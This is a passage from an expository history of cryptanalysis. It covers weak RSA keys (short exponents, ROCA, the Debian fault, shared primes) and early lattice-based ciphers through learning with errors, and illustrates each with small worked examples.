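The weakness follows from the relation e × d = 1 + k(p − 1)(q − 1), where k is a whole number. For large primes, (p − 1)(q − 1) is only slightly smaller than N, so the public fraction e/N is very close to the secret fraction k/d. If d is short, k/d has a small denominator, and few fractions with small denominators lie so close to e/N. An attacker can list the candidates quickly using continued fractions, which were also used to break the basic knapsack cipher.

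If p = 461 and q = 613, then N = 282,593, and the private exponent d = 7 has the matching public exponent e = 241,303. An early convergent of the continued fraction of 241,303/282,593 is 6/7. Substituting k = 6 and d = 7 into ed − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1) gives (p − 1)(q − 1) = (241,303 × 7 − 1)/6 = 281,520. Subtracting this from N and adding 1 gives the sum of the primes, 1,074. Their product is N, so the primes are easy to find.

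In 1999 Dan Boneh and Glenn Durfee raised Wiener's limit on vulnerable private exponents from about N^0.25 to N^0.292, which is nearly 600 bits for a 2,048-bit modulus. A 550-bit exponent, which would have been safe from Wiener's attack nine years earlier, was now vulnerable. They used LLL lattice reduction and built on a method Don Coppersmith had published in 1996. One step of their argument lacked a proof, but the attack worked in experiments. They hoped the approach would eventually reach N^0.5.

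Other users' keys did not become any easier to factor. An ordinary key generator fixes a small public exponent, usually 65,537, and computes the private exponent d from it. This d behaves much like a random number below N, so for a 2,048-bit key the chance that it falls under the Boneh-Durfee limit is around 1 in 2^1450. The weak keys are a tiny share of all RSA keys, but a generator designed to choose short private exponents produces only weak keys.

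### The ROCA flaw

In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues reported a flaw in a cryptographic library from Infineon Technologies, one of the largest makers of secure chips. The library ran inside identity cards, passports, security tokens and laptops. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the title of their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*.

The usual way to find a large prime is to pick random numbers of the right size and test each one. Most fail, often because a small prime such as 3 or 7 divides them, and each test takes time on a smartcard. Infineon's library instead built every candidate from a formula:

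p = k × M + (65537^a mod M).

Here M is the product of the first 39 or more primes, and it is the same for every key of a given length. The term "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a are random. Because 65,537 is a prime that does not divide M, its powers share no factor with M. The candidate p is therefore never divisible by any of the primes that make up M, so fewer candidates fail the test. Nemec and colleagues thought the formula was most likely chosen for speed.

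The formula also excludes nearly all primes of the required size. Suppose M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Of the 210 possible remainders, 48 are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Powers of 65,537 leave only 12 of these 48 when divided by 210, among them 17, 79 and 83. With the real M for 512-bit keys, about 2^216 remainders are not divisible by any of the small primes in M, and powers of 65,537 produce about 2^62 of them. Each prime in such a key has 256 binary digits but only 99 bits of randomness.

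The modulus has the same pattern, because multiplying two powers of 65,537 gives another power of 65,537. In the small example, 227 leaves a remainder of 17 and 79 leaves 79. Their product, 17,933, leaves 83, which is also on the list of 12. Anyone can therefore test a key's public part for the pattern in microseconds. A random 512-bit modulus has a 2^−154 chance of being flagged by accident. The test flagged all 3 million keys from the library and none of a million from OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library.

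Even after an affected key is recognised, 2^99 possible primes are far too many to try. The attack therefore combines the pattern with Coppersmith's 1996 method, which can compute the rest of a prime from about half of its bits. A 2,048-bit key has 1,024-bit primes, so an attacker needs about 512 bits of one prime, and a correct guess of its remainder modulo M supplies 971. There are too many possible remainders to guess from, so Nemec and colleagues replaced M with a smaller product of some of M's prime factors. The smaller product still supplied enough bits and reduced the number of guesses for a key of this size from about 2^255 to about 2^34.

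Their worst-case estimates, which are twice the expected cost, vary enormously with key length:

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon machines |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4,096 bits | 1.28 × 10^9 years | $4 × 10^11 |

The work divides easily among machines, so a thousand cores would need at most about seven weeks for a 2,048-bit key. The paper's abstract gives a rounder figure of 100 core-years for that length. Nemec and colleagues checked their estimates by factoring randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, picked the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and factored each within a week. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange thought graphics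 cards might cut the average cost to $2,000 in energy, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

Longer keys were not always safer. A 1,280-bit key was harder to factor than a 2,048-bit one. The library used the same M for 3,072-bit keys as for 2,048-bit keys, but attacking the longer primes required more known bits, which left the attacker fewer to spare. It used a larger M for 4,096-bit keys, which made them far easier to attack than 3,072-bit keys, though still impractical to factor. Estimating security from key length, as is normal for RSA, would have given the wrong level in every case.

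CRoCS, the research centre at Masaryk University where part of the team worked, stressed in its *Public disclosure* that the flaw did not depend on a faulty source of randomness. It affected every RSA key the library generated, but not keys with truly random primes. Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier had published a similar method for smartcards that uses a randomly chosen number where Infineon's library always used 65,537, and Nemec and colleagues judged that it did not have the same weakness.

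### Certified chips and Estonian identity cards

Devices containing the flawed library had been certified under the American FIPS 140-2 standard and the international Common Criteria, the latter at level EAL 5+. The library had been in use since 2012 or earlier. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied it without source code even for certification. FIPS 140-2 also gave designers a reason to construct primes, since it requires p − 1 and p + 1 each to have a prime factor of at least 101 bits.

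The discoverers did not have the source code either. They exported large numbers of keys from the cards, divided the keys' primes by small primes, and examined the remainders. Random primes spread almost evenly over the possible remainders, but these did not. The evidence was in the output of every affected card for at least five years, and an evaluator could have found it with the same statistics.

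Estonia was especially exposed, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents, file taxes, run companies and vote. The country has a public lookup service for keys, which let Nemec and colleagues check a random sample. About 55 percent of the keys from 130,152 citizens had the pattern, as did the keys of all 4,414 e-residents (foreigners with Estonian digital identities) in the sample. None of the 30,471 keys for mobile phones had it.

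The flaw affected around 800,000 cards, held by more than half of Estonia's 1.3 million people, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). In early November 2017 the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Most holders could keep their cards and renew the certificates through a software update, either remotely or in person. According to the authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), holders had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March 2018, or 95 percent of those in electronic use, and the government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. The authority knew of no case in which anyone had used the flaw to misuse an identity.

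The discoverers told Infineon about the problem in February 2017, told Estonia in late August, and published a first notice in October. Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, complained that neither Infineon nor the card manufacturer, Gemalto, had passed on the warning, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Spain also deactivated the certificates of identity cards produced since April 2015.

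By the time of the first notice, the researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and they thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Ten of the 41 laptops they examined contained a security chip that produced such keys. They found only 15 distinct affected keys among more than 100 million certificates from websites and other internet servers. Web servers rarely generate their keys on smartcard chips, so a survey of the web alone would have made vulnerable keys look very rare.

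### The Debian fault

Infineon's library misused adequate random numbers, but the second family of weak keys comes from generators that had hardly any randomness to use. In the best-known early case, a 2006 change to the version of OpenSSL shipped with Debian, a Linux operating system, removed almost all the unpredictable input to its random number generator.

The remaining randomness came mainly from the process ID, a number that the operating system assigns to each running program. By the time Luciano Bello discovered the fault in 2008, a key generated on an affected machine depended only on the process ID and the machine's architecture. This left 294,912 possible keys for each key size, according to Heninger (2017), a little over 2^18 and few enough for an attacker to generate them all in advance. A longer modulus did not help, because there were as few possible 4,096-bit keys as 1,024-bit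 keys.

Fixing the software did not repair keys that users had already generated. Four years later, Heninger and colleagues still found Debian's weak keys on 4,147 web hosts and on 53,141 hosts running SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Browser-trusted authorities had signed 17 of the affected certificates, 11 of them after the fault was announced.

### Two keys with a prime in common

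Unlike the Debian fault, shared primes can be exploited without knowing how the key generator works. Two moduli of realistic size may each be impossible to factor alone, but if they share a prime, anyone can find it by computing their greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly takes remainders. For example, with the moduli 323 and 437, dividing 437 by 323 leaves 114, dividing 323 by 114 leaves 95, and dividing 114 by 95 leaves 19. Because 19 divides 95 exactly, it is the greatest common divisor. Division then gives 323 = 17 × 19 and 437 = 19 × 23, which breaks both keys. For two 1,024-bit moduli, computing the greatest common divisor took about 15 microseconds on a mid-range 2012 computer.

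Properly generated keys should never share a prime. According to lecture slides from MIT, there are about 10^150 primes of 512 bits, the size used in 1,024-bit keys. A formula from the same slides gives a chance of less than 1 in 10^135 that any of 11 million random moduli share a prime.

In October 2011, Heninger and colleagues scanned the public internet for machines that offered encrypted web connections and retrieved certificates from 12.8 million of them. Between February and April 2012, they did the same for SSH and reached 10.2 million hosts. These scans and an earlier public collection gave them 11,170,883 distinct RSA moduli.

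These moduli form about 6 × 10^13 pairs, and comparing the pairs one at a time would have taken 30 years. The researchers used a faster method by Daniel Bernstein, which multiplies all the moduli together and then finds the greatest common divisor of each modulus and the product of all the others. If a third modulus, 899, were added to the two in the example, the method would compare 323 with 437 × 899 = 392,863 and again find 19. The method arranges the intermediate products and remainders in trees, so many moduli share most of the computation. The full computation took 1.3 hours on rented machines and cost about $5.

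"Mining Your Ps and Qs" (2012) reports factoring 16,717 distinct public keys, which revealed the private keys of 64,081 web hosts (0.50 percent) and 2,459 SSH hosts. Another 43,852 web hosts had the same key as an unrelated machine, apparently because the keys were generated with too little randomness. At least 5.23 percent of web hosts used a default key that the manufacturer had installed on every device of that model. Only two of the web certificates with factored keys were signed by an authority that browsers trust, and both had expired.

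Arjen Lenstra, Hughes and Augier (2012) independently reported a similar survey the same year, in *Ron was wrong, Whit is right*. They tested the assumption that different people make different random choices when they generate keys. Most keys worked as intended, but two out of every thousand RSA moduli offered no security. Of about 6.2 million certificates, 4.3 percent shared a modulus with another certificate.

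### How the devices came to share primes

Nearly all of the weak keys in the survey by Heninger and colleagues came from routers, firewalls, server management cards and similar equipment. These devices usually generate a key the first time they start up. A personal computer can draw randomness from the timing of keystrokes, mouse movements and disk accesses, but a new router has no keyboard, often has no disk, and may not have a working clock.

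Many of the devices ran Linux, which collects unpredictable events in a pool and uses them to generate random numbers for programs. One of its two interfaces, urandom, returns output immediately even if the pool is still empty. Heninger and colleagues simulated a small device by disabling the sources of randomness it would probably lack. They then started the machine 1,000 times and read from urandom when the SSH server would normally start. They got only 27 different outputs, and the most common one appeared in almost a quarter of the runs. On a typical start of an ordinary server, Linux first added fresh randomness to urandom 66 seconds after boot, when the SSH server had already read from it.

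Identical devices can generate keys that share only one prime because OpenSSL mixes the current time, in whole seconds, into its own pool whenever it draws a random number. Suppose two such devices start in the same state at the same second. If both finish before the clock advances, their keys are identical. If the clock advances while they are still searching for the first prime, both primes usually differ. If it advances during the search for the second prime, the first primes match and the second ones can differ. Two keys that share only one prime can both be factored. Heninger and colleagues generated 14 million keys under controlled conditions and found shared primes where this explanation predicted them. Slower simulated machines produced shared primes over a wider range of starting times.

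The small amount of randomness that OpenSSL added therefore made matters worse. Without it, devices in the same state would have produced identical keys. The devices' owners could have impersonated one another, but an outsider could not have factored the keys just by comparing public keys.

The pattern differed between products. Heninger and colleagues factored the keys of 12,688 out of 46,993 Juniper firewalls, and 59 percent of those keys shared one prime. Certain IBM management cards made each key by multiplying two primes from a set of only nine. That allows 36 different moduli, and all 576 cards in the survey had one of them. The clock could not account for this, and Hastings, Fried and Heninger attribute it to a bug in the code that generates primes (*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, 2016).

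The two research groups disagreed about how far RSA itself was to blame. Lenstra and colleagues concluded that RSA is "significantly riskier" than systems whose keys contain a single secret, such as the signature scheme DSA, because an RSA key depends on two secret primes. Kaminsky, in *Survey is good. Thesis is strange*, praised the data but rejected that conclusion. The measurements of Heninger and colleagues also count against it. DSA needs a fresh random number for every signature, and if a signer uses the same one for two different messages, anyone can compute the private key from the two signatures. Heninger and colleagues obtained DSA private keys for 105,728 SSH hosts this way, more than 40 times the number of SSH hosts whose RSA keys they had factored. They blamed the implementations of both schemes rather than the mathematics, but considered DSA the greater worry because even a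 perfectly generated DSA key is compromised if the device later runs short of randomness.

### Taiwanese smartcards

In 2013 Bernstein and colleagues found the same fault in Taiwan's national identity cards, even though smartcards, unlike cheap routers, exist mainly to protect keys. They examined a public database of 3.2 million RSA keys and found 103 that shared primes. Some of the shared primes had regularities that suggested what other badly generated primes might look like. The team then used an adaptation of Coppersmith's method to factor 81 more keys that shared no primes, for a total of 184. Nemec and colleagues believed this was the only practical use of Coppersmith's method against real RSA keys before their own.

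CRoCS attributes the Taiwanese keys to a manufacturing defect in the random number generators of some cards. The affected share, about 1 in 17,000, was far smaller than among network devices, so a check of even a few thousand cards might have found nothing. With ROCA, by contrast, every card with the flawed library produced weak keys, but no two of those keys needed to share a prime factor.

### How common shared primes have been since 2012

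Heninger and colleagues notified the manufacturers in 2012, and the maintainers of Linux changed its random number generator that July. Hastings and colleagues examined what followed by combining scans from July 2010 to May 2016. The scans contained 81.2 million distinct moduli, and they factored 313,330 of them.

Of 37 manufacturers warned about RSA keys, about half acknowledged the warning and only five published a security advisory. Juniper released two advisories in 2012, but the number of its devices with factorable keys kept rising for two more years. Hastings and colleagues tracked individual internet addresses and saw about 1,100 change from a vulnerable Juniper key to a sound one, while about 1,200 changed in the other direction. The number of vulnerable Juniper devices fell most in April 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, an unrelated flaw in OpenSSL. Nearly 30,000 Juniper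 devices then disappeared from the scans, apparently because their owners had taken them offline or blocked access rather than repaired the keys.

The same fault also appeared in new products. Huawei devices with factorable keys first showed up in April 2015, and the number of vulnerable D-Link and ADTRAN devices was growing. In the last web scan, from April 2016, 59,628 of 37.9 million hosts with RSA keys were vulnerable, or 0.16 percent, compared with 0.50 percent of all web hosts in 2011. The share fell mostly because the total number of web hosts grew while the number of vulnerable devices stayed fairly stable.

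The certificate company Keyfactor reported a much higher figure in 2019. Kilgallin and Vasko's *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* analysed 75 million RSA certificates from internet scans and found that at least 435,000, or 1 in 172, had a factorable key. Dark Reading's *Weak Crypto Practice Undermining IoT Device Security* reported that these certificates used nearly 250,000 distinct keys and described the result as 1 in 172 active certificates. But Keyfactor had gathered most of the certificates in nearly 140 scans between April 2015 and November 2017, and ran only one more scan, in July 2019. The figure therefore covers certificates seen at any time over those years, not just those active in 2019.

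Kilgallin and Vasko also compared the certificates from the scans with 100 million from Certificate Transparency logs, a comparison that does not depend on dates. These logs are public records of the certificates that browser-trusted authorities issue. Only five of the 100 million had a factorable key. The certificates from the scans were about 100,000 times as likely to have one, although both groups relied on the difficulty of factoring. Most of the difference came from small connected devices that had generated their own keys.

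Totals from different surveys are hard to compare because the number of pairs of keys grows with the square of the number of keys, so a larger collection exposes more shared primes even if the devices are no worse. Allshouse avoided this problem in *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* by drawing a random sample of 10 million keys for each year. The number of keys with a shared prime fell from over 20,000 in the 2015 sample to just over 1,200 in the 2021 sample. In a full collection of 86 million moduli, gathered over three months for the security company Bitsight, 13,652 had a shared prime.

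| Survey | Collection | Factorable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger and colleagues | 11.2 million moduli, 2010 to 2012 | 16,717 | 0.15% |
| Hastings and colleagues | 81.2 million moduli, 2010 to 2016 | 313,330 | 0.39% |
| Kilgallin and Vasko | 75 million certificates, 2015 to 2019 | 435,000 | 0.58% |
| Allshouse | 86 million moduli, three months | 13,652 | 0.016% |

Most of the devices Allshouse found were models that earlier surveys had identified. Fewer than 4 percent had a certificate with a start date of January 2020 or later, although some manufacturers set arbitrary dates. The decline therefore seems to have come from better new products and the slow retirement of old ones. The 13,652 keys were still in use on 41,225 machines. Utilities were ten times as likely as financial organisations to have one.

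### Sound alone, weak in a population

The number 437 is a weak key only because somebody else published 323, which shares its factor 19. Both factors of 437 are prime and similar in size, and at full length such a key would pass any test of a single RSA modulus. Most other classes of weak RSA key can be detected by testing one key for a short private exponent, Infineon's pattern or membership of Debian's list, but finding a shared prime requires comparing keys from different devices.

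A manufacturer can easily miss the fault. Chi, Enright and McGrew point out in *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates* that generating many keys in succession on one device will not reveal it, because the device gathers randomness as it runs. A tester has to compare the first key from each of many devices. Suppose the devices start from one of a million equally likely states. Ten devices form 45 pairs, so the chance of a match is about 45 in a million. Ten thousand devices with the same faulty generator form about 50 million pairs, and around 50 of those should match.

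Matches can also be used to estimate how little randomness there was. Chi and two colleagues at Cisco calculate that if 100 devices produce only 95 distinct values, the most likely number of possible values is 957. They applied such tests to 200 million certificates that Cisco had issued for its own products between 2002 and 2021. They found factorable or duplicate keys in five current or recently supported products and in a long list of older ones that together accounted for over 4 million devices. One of the newer products was an office telephone. With the private key from one phone, an attacker on the same network could make and receive calls as the owner of another phone that had the same key.

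The number of factored keys is a poor guide to the number of weak ones. For one product in the 2012 survey, Heninger and colleagues could factor the keys of only 2 devices out of 10,932, but they advised treating all the keys as suspect because they came from the same kind of generator. Devices of models with known faults made up 7.68 percent of all web hosts in the survey, about 15 times the share whose keys the researchers had factored. Some of the unfactored keys may have been sound, but others may have needed only one more device with a shared prime to come online before they could be factored.

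## The first lattice schemes, 1996 to 2006

An RSA user who avoids short exponents, Infineon's formula and shared primes still has no proof that the resulting key is hard to factor. Even a proof that factoring is hard in the worst case would not help, because the user cannot tell which numbers are the hardest, as Miklós Ajtai explains in *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems* (1998). In 1996, Ajtai had proved a theorem that seemed to solve this problem. It describes a simple way to generate random lattices and shows that anyone who can find short vectors in them can also solve certain problems in every lattice, including the hardest ones. Until then, cryptographers had used lattices only to break ciphers, according to Regev's *Lattice-based Cryptography*.

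### Ajtai's theorem

Ajtai's problem, now called the short integer solution problem, starts with a list of random vectors, each with n whole-number entries between 0 and q − 1. The task is to add and subtract some of the vectors so that every entry of the total is a multiple of q. With q = 11 and the list (3, 8), (7, 2), (9, 5), (10, 9), the first, third and fourth vectors add up to (22, 22). A vector may be used more than once, but only a few times, since taking any vector q times would solve the problem trivially. The combinations that give multiples of q form a lattice, and a solution is a short vector in it.

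The problem closely resembles the one behind the knapsack ciphers, because solving it means finding a subset of a list with a particular sum. But the list here consists of uniformly random vectors, whereas a Merkle-Hellman list is a disguised easy list.

Ajtai proved that if a program solves at least half of these random instances, another program can use it to estimate the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice and to find a shortest basis, both to within a factor of n^c for some constant c. The theorem still holds if the first program solves only a small share of the instances, such as 1/n, though the second program then takes longer. So if every efficient method fails on some lattices, almost all the random instances must be hard too.

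The proof turns an arbitrary lattice into random instances. Peikert (2016), in *A Decade of Lattice Cryptography*, outlines the modern version:

1. Starting from a long basis, pick many random lattice vectors that are well spread out.
2. Write each one as a whole-number combination of the basis vectors, and keep only the remainders of the coefficients after division by q. These remainders look uniformly random whatever the lattice is, so the program for random instances works on them.
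3. The program returns a small combination whose coefficients are all multiples of q. The same combination of the original lattice vectors is q times another lattice vector, so divide it by q to get that vector.
4. Because the combination is small and q is large, the new vector is at most half as long as the longest one in the starting basis. Repeat with the new, shorter vectors until they stop shrinking.

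A designer who relies on factoring has to avoid even numbers and perhaps other weak classes that nobody has identified. Regev points out that a designer who uses Ajtai's instances does not have this concern. If a weak class made up more than a negligible share of them, a program that solved only that class would be enough to solve the problem for every lattice.

The theorem still assumes that the worst lattices are hard, which nobody has proved and which does not follow from P ≠ NP. Short vectors must be hard to find even approximately, to within a factor of n or more, and Peikert cites evidence that approximation this loose is not NP-hard. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it does not establish how large the dimension must be.

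### Discrete logarithms in a fixed group

Number theory already had a weaker kind of worst-case to average-case reduction. A problem is randomly self-reducible if anyone can turn a given instance into a random instance of the same problem, then convert the random instance's answer into the answer to the original. The discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent used in a modular exponentiation, has this property.

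For example, suppose someone wants to know which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. They pick a random exponent, say 9, and multiply 7 by 3^9, which leaves a remainder of 13. If a program finds that 13 comes from the exponent 4, they subtract 9 to get −5. Exponents repeat every 16 steps, so the answer is 11. Because the 9 was random, 13 was as likely as any other nonzero remainder. A program that worked for only 1 percent of remainders would therefore solve any instance after about 100 attempts on average, each with a new random exponent.

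For a given prime, then, either nearly all discrete logarithms are hard or none are. But the reduction works only within a fixed group, here the nonzero remainders modulo 17. Peikert notes that it does not show which groups are hard, and that their difficulty seems to vary widely. A designer still has to choose a group, and might choose one from a weak class. By contrast, Ajtai's theorem covers every lattice of a given dimension, so the designer has to choose only the sizes.

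### The Ajtai-Dwork cipher

Ajtai's random lattices gave a one-way function but no public-key encryption. In December 1996 Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork presented the first cipher with both a trapdoor and a worst-case proof. Their paper, *A Public-Key Cryptosystem with Worst-Case/Average-Case Equivalence* (1996), proves the cipher secure unless there is an efficient way to find a "unique" shortest vector in every lattice that has one. Unique here means that every vector pointing in a different direction is much longer.

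The private key is a secret vector. Multiplying its entries by the matching entries of a point and adding the results gives a number. The points for which this number is whole form evenly spaced parallel sheets. The public key is a large collection of random points very close to these sheets.

In two dimensions, the secret vector might be (0.3, 0.4). Its inner product with the point (2.01, 1.02) is 0.603 + 0.408 = 1.011, and with (0.98, 4.26) it is 1.998. Both results are nearly whole numbers, so both points are close to a sheet and could be in the public key. To send a 1, the sender adds up a random selection of public points. The sum of these two, (2.99, 5.28), gives 3.009, which is still nearly whole. To send a 0, the sender picks a random point such as (3.1, 4.2), which gives 2.61. The recipient can tell a 1 from a 0, with an occasional error when a random point happens to lie near a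 sheet. The proof shows that anyone else who can tell them apart could find unique shortest vectors in every lattice.

In 1998 Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern showed in *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem* how to recover the private key at small sizes. Their attack looks for public points that almost cancel out when added and subtracted. The same combination of the whole numbers belonging to their sheets must then be exactly 0, because it is a whole number smaller than 1 in size. Lattice reduction finds many such combinations. Together they reveal which sheet each point is near, and solving linear equations then gives the secret vector.

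In 8 dimensions the attack took less than four hours. In 32 dimensions, Nguyen and Stern ran only part of it, but estimated that one machine could collect enough combinations in under 100 days. A 32-dimensional public key already takes up 20 megabytes, and each message bit becomes 6,144 bits of ciphertext. Peikert estimates that a secure version would need hundreds of dimensions and a public key of several gigabits.

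The attack is consistent with the proof, because in 32 dimensions even the worst instances are easy. The proof concerns lattices in which every vector not parallel to the shortest is more than n^8 times as long, which is a factor of about 10^12 for n = 32. The LLL algorithm always finds a vector at most 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest, a factor of 65,536 for n = 32, so the vector it finds must be parallel to the shortest. The same argument works for any dimension up to about 100.

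Nguyen and Stern also proved a converse to the security theorem, showing that anyone who can find sufficiently close lattice points can tell encrypted zeros from encrypted ones. Breaking the cipher is therefore not NP-hard, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Regev's *New Lattice Based Cryptographic Constructions* (2003) reduced the factor in the security guarantee from about n^7 to n^1.5, which allows security to rest on a weaker assumption, but the public key still grew roughly as n^4.

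### GGH encryption

In 1997 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Shai Halevi proposed a more practical cipher, GGH, whose keys grow only as n^2. It had no worst-case proof. The private key is a short basis of a lattice, and the public key is a long basis of the same lattice. The sender uses the entries of the message as coefficients of the public basis vectors, which gives a lattice point, and adds a small error to each coordinate. The recipient uses the short basis to find the nearest lattice point, which removes the error.

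The designers tested the known attacks and concluded that the cipher was secure in practice in about 300 dimensions or more. They published five challenges, each with a public key and a ciphertext, in dimensions from 200 to 400. *Cryptanalysis of the Goldreich-Goldwasser-Halevi Cryptosystem from Crypto '97* (Nguyen, 1999) solved four of them by exploiting the fact that every coordinate of the error was 3 or −3.

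A two-dimensional example shows the leak. The private basis is (20, 1) and (−1, 20), and the public basis is (39, 22) and (97, 65). The message (10, 3) gives the lattice point 10 × (39, 22) + 3 × (97, 65) = (681, 415). Adding the error (3, −3) gives the ciphertext (684, 412).

An attacker adds 3 to both coordinates, so that each error becomes 6 or 0. Both are multiples of 6, so the error does not affect the remainders after division by 6. The new point, (687, 415), leaves remainders of 3 and 1. If the message is (x, y), then 39x + 97y must leave a remainder of 3 and 22x + 65y must leave a remainder of 1. The only solution modulo 6 is x = 4 and y = 3, which are the remainders of the true message entries, 10 and 3.

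This also makes the rest of the message easier to find. Subtracting 4 × (39, 22) + 3 × (97, 65) from the ciphertext leaves (237, 129), and dividing by 6 gives (39.5, 21.5). The nearest lattice point is (39, 22), the first public basis vector taken once, so the first entry of the message is 4 + 6 × 1 = 10. Dividing by 6 also reduces the error in each coordinate from 3 to 0.5. In high dimensions, lattice reduction is much more likely to find the nearest point when the error is this small.

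Some public keys allow several solutions modulo 6, but usually only a few, and the attacker can try each one. Nguyen's results for the challenges were:

| Dimension | Solutions modulo 6 | Time to recover the message |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 250 | 2 | 1 hour |
| 300 | 6 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 350 | 6 | 4 hours 30 minutes, after first reducing the public basis |
| 400 | 1 | Unsolved |

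Nguyen had already solved the 200-dimensional challenge in 1997 with older methods, but they took a few days. The 400-dimensional message remained secret, although the attack revealed every entry modulo 6. This cut the possible values of each entry from 256 to 42 or 43. One of GGH's designers declared the scheme "dead" after hearing the results.

Finding the nearest lattice point is NP-hard in general, but GGH could use only instances in which the point was unusually close, because even the private basis can remove only small errors. Choosing each error at random between −3 and 3 would have stopped the leak, but it would have made the errors smaller on average and helped the older attacks. Nguyen thought that even a repaired version would need at least 400 dimensions, where the public key takes up 1.8 megabytes. He concluded that, without major improvements, lattice ciphers could not seriously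 compete with RSA.

### NTRU

Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman devised a much more compact scheme, NTRU, in 1996 and published it in 1998. In *NTRU*, they promised "reasonably short, easily created keys, high speed, and low memory requirements". The scheme's keys are polynomials, each representing many lattice vectors, because cyclically shifting its coefficients gives another vector in the same lattice.

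A version with single numbers in place of polynomials shows how the scheme works, though it offers no security. The recipient chooses a modulus, 101, and two small secret numbers, s = 7 and g = 3. The public key is h = 73, because 7 × 73 leaves a remainder of 6, or 2 × 3, when divided by 101. To send the bit 1, the sender picks a small random number, 2, computes 73 × 2 + 1 = 147, and sends the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 46. The recipient multiplies 46 by 7 and again takes the remainder, which is 19. This equals 2 × 3 × 2 + 1 × 7, because that sum is less than 101. The first term is always even, so an odd result means the bit was 1.

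An NTRU public key looks like a random polynomial, but it is a quotient of two polynomials with small coefficients. According to Peikert, nobody had reduced a worst-case lattice problem to any standard version of breaking NTRU. The first proposed parameters were too small, but as of 2016 the cipher had withstood considerable efforts to break it with suitable ones.

### Signatures that revealed the key

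The GGH proposal also included a signature scheme based on the same two bases. The signer converts the message to a point and uses the short basis to find a nearby lattice point, which is the signature. Anyone can use the public basis to check that the signature is in the lattice and close to the message's point. NTRUSign, from NTRU Cryptosystems, used the same method with NTRU's compact lattices.

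Many lattice points are close enough to a message's point to be valid signatures, and the signer's choice among them depends on the secret basis. The difference between the message's point and the signature is always a combination of the secret basis vectors with coefficients between −1/2 and 1/2. In two dimensions, these differences fill a parallelogram whose sides are the secret vectors, so anyone who plots enough of them can recover the secret basis.

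Nobody can see the shape directly in hundreds of dimensions. Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo had pointed out that signatures leak information, but it was unclear whether the leak made realistic attacks possible. NTRUSign's designers estimated that significant information would leak after 10,000 signatures, but all the attacks they identified needed at least 100 million signatures.

Nguyen and Regev (2006), in *Learning a Parallelepiped*, recovered the shape in two stages. First, they used averages over many signatures to find how the shape was stretched and skewed, and transformed it into a cube. Then, to find the cube's orientation, they measured how far the transformed points extend in a given direction, raised these distances to the fourth power and took the average, which is lowest along the cube's edges. A program that starts in a random direction and keeps adjusting it to lower the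 average therefore ends up near an edge. Reversing the transformation gives an approximate secret vector, and rounding its entries to whole numbers often gives the exact one. Statisticians already used similar methods to separate mixed signals.

The attack needed 90,000 signatures to recover an NTRUSign key of a proposed standard size, with 502 dimensions. It failed with 80,000, even after 5,000 starts. William Whyte then noticed that shifting the entries of one difference in a circle gives 251 points inside the same shape. This works because of the same symmetry that makes NTRU keys compact. With this trick, 400 signatures were enough, which reduced the number by a factor of about 225.

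This attack worked on NTRUSign without "perturbation", an extra step that makes the shape more complicated. Half of the parameter choices in a draft standard at the time omitted this step. Nguyen and Regev considered it essential but did not know whether it was sufficient. According to Peikert, later researchers extended the attack to break the perturbed version. Nguyen and Regev also recovered the secret keys for GGH signatures at all five challenge sizes, including 400 dimensions, where the encryption challenge had remained unsolved. They used simulated signature data because GGH's designers had published no signature challenges.

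The signer used the trapdoor to sign each message, and each signature revealed a little about the trapdoor's shape. None of these attacks found short vectors in a general lattice from its public basis alone.

### Learning with errors

In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a problem that combined a worst-case guarantee with much smaller keys than Ajtai-Dwork. Learning with errors, or LWE, asks for a list of n secret numbers, given many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with four secret numbers and the modulus 17. Two of its equations are:

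14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17)

13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16 (mod 17)

The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11). Substituting it gives 7 and 0, so each equation is off by 1, since 16 is one less than 0 modulo 17. Without the errors, standard elimination would find the secret from about four equations. But elimination combines many equations, and their errors add up until the result contains almost no information.

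In general, each equation has n coefficients chosen uniformly at random from 0 to q − 1. Its right-hand side is the true total plus a random error, reduced modulo q. The errors usually follow a bell curve rounded to whole numbers. The curve's width is proportional to αq, where α is a small fraction.

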